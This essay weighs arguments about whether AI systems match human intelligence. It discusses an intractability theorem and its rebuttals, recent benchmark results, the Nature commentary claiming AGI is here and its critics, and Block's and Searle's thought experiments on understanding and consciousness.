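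It is unclear how much of a body even a human mind needs. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described Madeleine J., a sixty-year-old woman who had been blind from birth and had never used her hands. She had learned a great deal from books that others read to her. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who started Cyc, cited her as evidence that intelligence needs very little body. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, and a body with an inside and an outside that others could move around in the world. That is true, but having such a body is a much weaker requirement than having the skilled, active body of the driver.

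Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue for a more general limit in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They say that the brain is a complex system that no mathematical model can capture well enough to run on a computer, and that engineers could match human intelligence only by building such a model. Even if they are right about the brain, the second claim is doubtful, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without modelling his brain.

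### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most technical recent argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a human-like program is possible in principle. But they claim to have proved that finding one by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time or data required grows so fast with the complexity of the situations the program must handle that nobody could ever supply it. For example, if each extra bit in the description of a situation doubled the work, 100 extra bits would multiply it by about 10³⁰.

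They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless examples of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation whose description has length at most n, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in s. The left side is the chance that the program picks a human-like behaviour, and |B_s|/|B| is the chance of doing so by guessing. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but not faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. So if 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and a program that succeeds 6% of the time would be good enough. The engineer also doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

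The proof works by contradiction:

1. Someone receives examples that pair inputs with yes-or-no answers. They know that either a short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that no fast method can always tell which is the case, given standard assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.
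3. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones.
4. If the program did better than a coin, a good program must exist. If it didn't after enough attempts, there probably isn't one. The method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which contradicts step 2.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks like a mind. They say the same of single abilities such as language and reasoning, arguing that if engineers could build all the parts and combine them quickly, they would have solved the whole problem quickly.

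### Where the proof goes wrong

In step 3, the learning method receives examples that may have nothing to do with people. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies this as the central mistake. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on Hirahara's examples without any contradiction. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every kind of data that a computer can generate quickly, including answers scrambled by a secret code. But computer scientists have known of limits like this since the 1980s.

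Guerzhoy shows that if the proof worked, it would also work with "human behaviour" replaced by "labels for the photographs in ImageNet". Learning to label those photographs would then be intractable, but neural networks have done it well since 2012. Even learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones would be intractable.

Other worst-case results are just as easy to misread. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) discusses a proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that training can be intractable even for a network with two hidden units. Engineers still train far larger networks every day, because the proof concerns the hardest possible sets of training examples, not the ones engineers typically have.

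Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* makes a similar objection to van Rooij and colleagues' illustration, in which even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Nearly all of them are nonsense that no sensible program would consider. A phone's autocorrect also faces too many possibilities to check one by one, yet it does much better than chance. The theorem depends on Hirahara's result, so Gyges is wrong to treat it as basically a counting argument, but he is right that human behaviour has patterns a learner can exploit.

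If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would seem to rule out human learning as well. A child in Lisbon learns within a few years to talk and act much like other people there, and does far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues let Dr. Ingenia use any method, and they assume that thinking is computation, so the child's way of learning should be among the methods available. They could reply that evolution has prepared the child's brain to learn human ways. That is surely part of the explanation, but it also means that the right starting assumptions can make the problem manageable. Engineers can build useful assumptions into a network too, as they did for images.

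Evolution raises a related problem. Guerzhoy (2026) considers the claim that no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language. Since the Earth did produce them, either the standard assumptions about hard problems are false or humans are an almost impossibly lucky accident. This is a good reply to sweeping claims about human-level ability, but a weaker one to van Rooij and colleagues, because they write about an engineer trying to copy an existing pattern of behaviour, and evolution had no such aim. The child in Lisbon does have a pattern to copy, so that comparison is a stronger objection to their argument.

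None of this proves that machines can learn everything people do, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and a reason why that behaviour in particular is hard to learn, and no one has either.

### The theorem's predictions and the results of 2025 and 2026

Van Rooij and colleagues also say what their theorem should lead people to observe, so their interpretation can be checked against test results.

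| Prediction | Results |
|---|---|
| Performance can't scale up to complex situations | The length of programming task that models complete half the time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Claude Mythos in 2026 |
| Errors will stay large, however much AI improves | The best score on the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September |
| Single abilities, such as language and reasoning, are out of reach too | GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing in *A Definition of AGI*, and the best models were nearly perfect in Ackerman's game about what others know |
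| Rigorous tests will reveal behaviour unlike that of people | Models often agree with opposite statements on personality questionnaires, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff's work |

The first three predictions have done badly. The fourth has done better, but many people who think AI can learn human abilities would have made it too. Van Rooij and colleagues also write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. This makes the prediction hard to refute, since they can blame any AI's success on an easy test.

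The theorem has two possible defences. The first is that it concerns what happens as situations become longer without limit, so no finite set of results can contradict it. That is correct, but people only ever face situations of limited length, and the theorem doesn't establish the length at which the difficulty begins. The second is that the theorem is about resembling people, not outperforming them. Astra took about half as many actions as the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, which is impressive but not especially human-like. However, this defence gives up the claim that matters most for coverage, because the theorem would not rule out a system that could match or beat people at everything on a list of abilities while behaving quite differently from them.

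The results haven't changed van Rooij's mind. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University news release about her 2026 article with Olivia Guest, she says that even with astronomical resources, technology companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition.

### Redefining intelligence after each success

When a machine does something that people thought required intelligence, many decide that it didn't after all. This is known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler put it this way: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Applied strictly, this definition would mean that AI covered none of human intelligence, whatever it could do.

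But some changes of mind are reasonable. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue showed that fast search was enough to win at chess, which made chess a bad test of general intelligence. People would have been wrong to keep using it just to be consistent.

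A redefinition is easier to trust if it comes before a machine succeeds. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard when it repeated this after Astra's result. A critic who changes the test afterwards should at least be able to name something the system still can't do and say what result would change their mind, but a critic who just objects that "it's only calculation" does neither.

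Asking for more evidence doesn't always mean redefining the ability. A machine that passes a medical exam may still need a separate memory test, because a high score in one area predicts a machine's other abilities less well than it predicts a person's.

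## Judging what matched performance shows about a mind

People could still disagree about whether a system has a mind even if it did at least as well as a typical adult on every test in a list. Careful testing rules out memorised answers and shortcuts, but two people who accept all the scores can disagree about whether the system understands the stories it answers questions about or only produces the right answers. Models now pass the Turing test and many other behavioural tests, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether what goes on inside them deserves names such as "understanding" and "theory of mind".

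In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) confidently answer yes. The four authors work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science.

### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition that many people use: a generally intelligent system can handle nearly every mental task that people can. It needs breadth, meaning abilities in many areas, and depth, meaning strong performance in them. Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California San Diego, lists four things that they think general intelligence doesn't require:

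- Perfection. Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialism.
- Universality. No individual can do every cognitive task.
- Human likeness. The human brain is only one way to build a mind.
- Superintelligence. A system can be generally intelligent without exceeding people.

They then look for evidence at three levels. The lowest, the Turing test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In their view, the leading language models of February 2026 had reached the lower two levels. Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the actual humans as human.

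The step from these results to intelligence relies on a comparison with other people. We don't look inside a colleague's head to check that she understands. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes Chen and colleagues as saying that "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. Someone who finds every pavement in town wet concludes that it has rained, because nothing else explains the evidence as well. The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

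1. A system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do.
2. We credit other people with general intelligence because it best explains what they say and do.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. The leading models meet it, on stronger evidence than we usually ask of a person.
5. So they are generally intelligent.

### Four objections and the authors' answers

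Language models sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence. Chen and colleagues reply that people do too, because of false memories and biases, and nobody concludes that people lack intelligence. Elisa Freschi, commenting at Daily Nous, objects that models make different kinds of mistake from people. That difference matters to anyone who relies on a model, but it doesn't show a lack of intelligence. Another commenter makes the better objection that a human expert usually knows where their knowledge is shaky. Chen and colleagues add that hallucination is becoming less common in current models, but a model that makes fewer mistakes may still be unable to tell which of its answers are doubtful.

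Language models also have no bodies. Chen and colleagues answer that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence. But Hawking had full use of his body until his early twenties, so his case doesn't show that a mind could develop without one. More fundamentally, Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. They could reasonably leave movement out of their definition, as *A Definition of AGI* does, but they would have to say so from the start.

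Children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. One reply is that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection if learning is one of the abilities being compared, as it is for Burnell and colleagues, because the player who took ten years is worse at learning.

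The last of the four objections is that models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner replies that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the oracle comparison doesn't address this. Whether it does require this depends again on the list. Keeping house for a week takes initiative, such as noticing unprompted that the milk has run out, while answering questions about housekeeping does not.

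### Where the critics part company

The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects to the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence. In *Turing cycles*, he calls such intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. He also complains that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which makes people think of superintelligence and film robots. He is right about those associations, but he blames the term on the recent habit of calling all machine learning AI, which is doubtful because researchers had a book with AGI in its title by 2007. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) support his main point in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unlike those of people, which a single verdict of "human-level" would hide.

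Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects both the definition and the inference. He argues that a definition based on doing tasks can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation of it, just as a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to rule out pyrite. He thinks that intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another, and that abilities in mathematics and language result from it.

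Feser objects that we don't need to infer from computers' performance whether they are intelligent, because we already know how they work. Nobody weighs hypotheses about whether the magicians Penn and Teller do real magic, because we know they use sleight of hand. Feser says we likewise know that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings, so they can only simulate intelligence.

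The point about gold is fair. The comparison with magicians is much weaker, because real magic would by definition need something beyond ordinary causes, and people disagree about whether thought does. Brain cells also respond to physical signals. One reader of Feser's blog asked how people come to grasp meanings if they can learn only from physical signals. The post contains no answer, though Feser refers readers to his book *Immortal Souls* for a fuller defence.

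In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) accepts that we judge people by their behaviour but denies that we should judge machines in the same way. He argues that we can explain what language models do without mentioning understanding, because engineers built them to predict the next word fragment, whereas we have no such alternative explanation of human behaviour.

But we can know what training rewarded without knowing how the trained model works. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but that doesn't explain how a student solves an equation. Leon Bergen, one of the *Nature* authors, says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful". People would also seem to fail Vannacci's standard if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of nerve cells.

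Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, gives a better version of this objection in the comments at Daily Nous. He argues that an inference to the best explanation should use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A glance is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery shop grew on a tree, until we learn that many people have been making convincing fake fruit. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that engineers have trained language models to produce the signs by which we recognise thought, so testing the models by those signs is circular. Both are good reasons to demand more evidence from a machine than from a person. But we can look for that evidence, as a shopper can cut open an apple to check it, and neither argument shows that it would count against the machine.

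In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that performing well does not show that a system has the ability, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. They cite a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers.

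This is a real difference, but it is a difference in behaviour. A test that scored confidence as well as the final rating would have detected it, so the example is an argument for better tests. A difference in process alone wouldn't justify denying the ability.

### What counts as having the ability

Salvaggio traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. That assumption is closer to behaviourism, an older view that being thirsty, for example, is just being disposed to drink when offered water.

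Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it, how it affects other mental states and what behaviour it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. His behaviour alone suggests that he expects sunshine, but his belief is still about rain because of how it combines with what he wants. For a functionalist, either brain cells or silicon chips could play the role, so a machine could have beliefs. But it would need internal states connected in the right way, and good answers are only evidence that it has them.

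Some evidence suggests that these connections can be weak in language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model's actions as an agent sometimes fit badly with what it writes. Suppose a model controlling a robot writes that the ice on a pond is too thin to walk on, and then sends the robot across. Something in the model plays part of the role of a belief about the ice, but it doesn't prevent the crossing, as a person's belief would. The model would still get full marks on a test made up of written questions, because the test wouldn't measure what it does.

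The best-known objection to functionalism comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1978 imagined the whole population of China phoning one another in a pattern that copied the activity of brain cells in someone in pain. The calls would play the same role as the signals in the brain, yet it seems absurd that China would be in pain. David Cole replied by imagining that each of your brain cells is conscious. Those cells would find it just as absurd that together they produced somebody who understands English, and they would be wrong. Cole's story shows that a feeling of absurdity is poor evidence about what large systems can do, though it doesn't prove functionalism.

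### The machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block asks whether the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say would be enough for intelligence. He imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, perhaps basing the replies on what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further message from the judge, the machine searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

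The machine has a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because someone else thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of those games is not evidence that the man is brilliant.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, but he doesn't require that process to be human. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he argues, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked differently. His machine example rules out one kind of process and leaves many others open. Functionalists can also accept that the machine is unintelligent, since it has no beliefs or wishes that affect one another.

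One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block considers an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that this doesn't matter, because a claim about what the word "intelligence" means has to hold for imaginary machines too. Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block replied that the amendment supports his point, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine.

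Block is right about the concept, but Dennett's condition is more useful for judging real machines. A model made of a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It could store only a minute fraction of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so when it responds sensibly to a new one, it can't be looking the answer up. Maudlin instead says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes the disputed point, that the models are unintelligent.

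Researchers can do better by examining how a model reaches its answers. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion among philosophers on Leiter Reports, points to circuits inside language models that detect a new pattern in the input text and continue it. He finds it strained to explain these circuits as blending stored examples. If Block is right, this is the kind of evidence that matters, and test scores can't provide it.

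### The Chinese room

A more radical argument in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) would apply even to a program with rich internal workings. He was responding to a program that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so.

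Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters to the rules, copies out other characters and passes them back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* has three steps:

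1. If running the right program is enough to understand Chinese, then anything that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. So running the right program isn't enough.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

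Cole and Block think there might then be two minds in one head. If the people outside asked in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers wouldn't describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anybody understands the questions, that person has a different history and different opinions from Searle, so we can't infer from Searle's ignorance whether that person understands. This is a good answer to step 2, but it doesn't establish that any such person exists.

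Searle's Chinese room story also makes the program seem simpler than a modern one would be. If a language model needed 100 billion multiplications for each word fragment, and Searle did one every second without a break, each fragment would take him more than 3,000 years. Most people's sense that nothing in the room understands Chinese comes from picturing a man who can follow the rule book in a few hours.

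Searle anticipated the comparison with other people, too. He replied that the question is what he attributes to others when he says they have minds, not how he knows that they have them. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to credit it with a mind, until we learned that it was only running a program. So he and Chen and colleagues could agree about all the behaviour, but they disagree about whether a program could explain it completely without any understanding being present. Ali Hasan, a commenter at Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues don't address this in *Nature*. They say that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different, and the man in the room could also write down correct predictions.

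Searle accepted that machines can think, because he thought that brains are machines. He also thought that other materials might produce understanding if they had the same causal powers as a brain. His Chinese room argument doesn't limit what a program can do, since the room answers every question correctly. Someone who accepts the argument can still agree that a system matches people on every test.

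### Whether consciousness belongs on the list

Most test scores leave out understanding, feeling and consciousness, which critics of AI often treat as the abilities that matter most. Part of understanding is easy to test. Someone who understands a story about a man served a bad hamburger can say what the story leaves out, predict what would have happened if the hamburger had been good, and notice when a retelling contradicts the story. Part of feeling can be tested too, because an observer can see signs of a friend's sadness.

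A test can show that a system notices damage to its arm, protects the arm and reports the problem, but it can't show that the system experiences pain. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and others who feel none but behave exactly as if they did. If experience has a functional role, as many functionalists believe, better knowledge of a system's internal workings might some day help detect it, but the tests used to compare AI with people don't measure experience.

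Asking a system whether it is conscious doesn't help much either. Another contributor to Leiter Reports points out that developers have trained models to say they aren't conscious, so a denial is no evidence. A claim to be conscious would be equally hard to believe, because the model learned to write from people who often describe their experiences.

Adding feeling, consciousness and understanding in Searle's sense to a list of abilities can greatly change a coverage figure without anyone measuring anything new. Suppose a system reaches the human level on all ten abilities on a list, so its coverage is 100%. If someone adds these three items, its coverage is between 77% (10 of 13) and 100%, and no test can narrow that range. Under a rule that counts only the weakest ability, the result could be anything from zero to full marks.

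Feser's position is even harder to express as a percentage. He thinks a machine only simulates human abilities and has none of them, so its coverage would be zero even before anyone added consciousness to the list. It would therefore be clearer to give the coverage of testable functions and state separately that nobody has measured experience, which is more accurate than scoring experience as zero.

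Understanding and consciousness should also have separate entries. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a program might understand language without being conscious, and a robot might be about as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

### Abilities and moral standing

One participant in the Leiter Reports discussion thinks people care about human-level intelligence largely because they need to decide whether AI systems are moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. Coverage is a poor guide to that. A newborn baby would score close to zero on *A Definition of AGI*, and a pig can't read or do calculus, but it is wrong to torment either, mainly because they can suffer. Searle thought we credit dogs with mental states for two reasons, neither of which depends on how many tests a dog could pass: their behaviour makes no sense otherwise, and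 they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

A system could also match people on every ability in the list and feel nothing. If moral standing depends on the capacity to suffer, such a system would have none. Some philosophers base moral standing on other things, such as having goals of one's own or being able to reason about right and wrong. On those views, certain abilities would help qualify a machine for moral standing, but we could know that it had 90% of the abilities on a list without knowing whether it had the ones that mattered.
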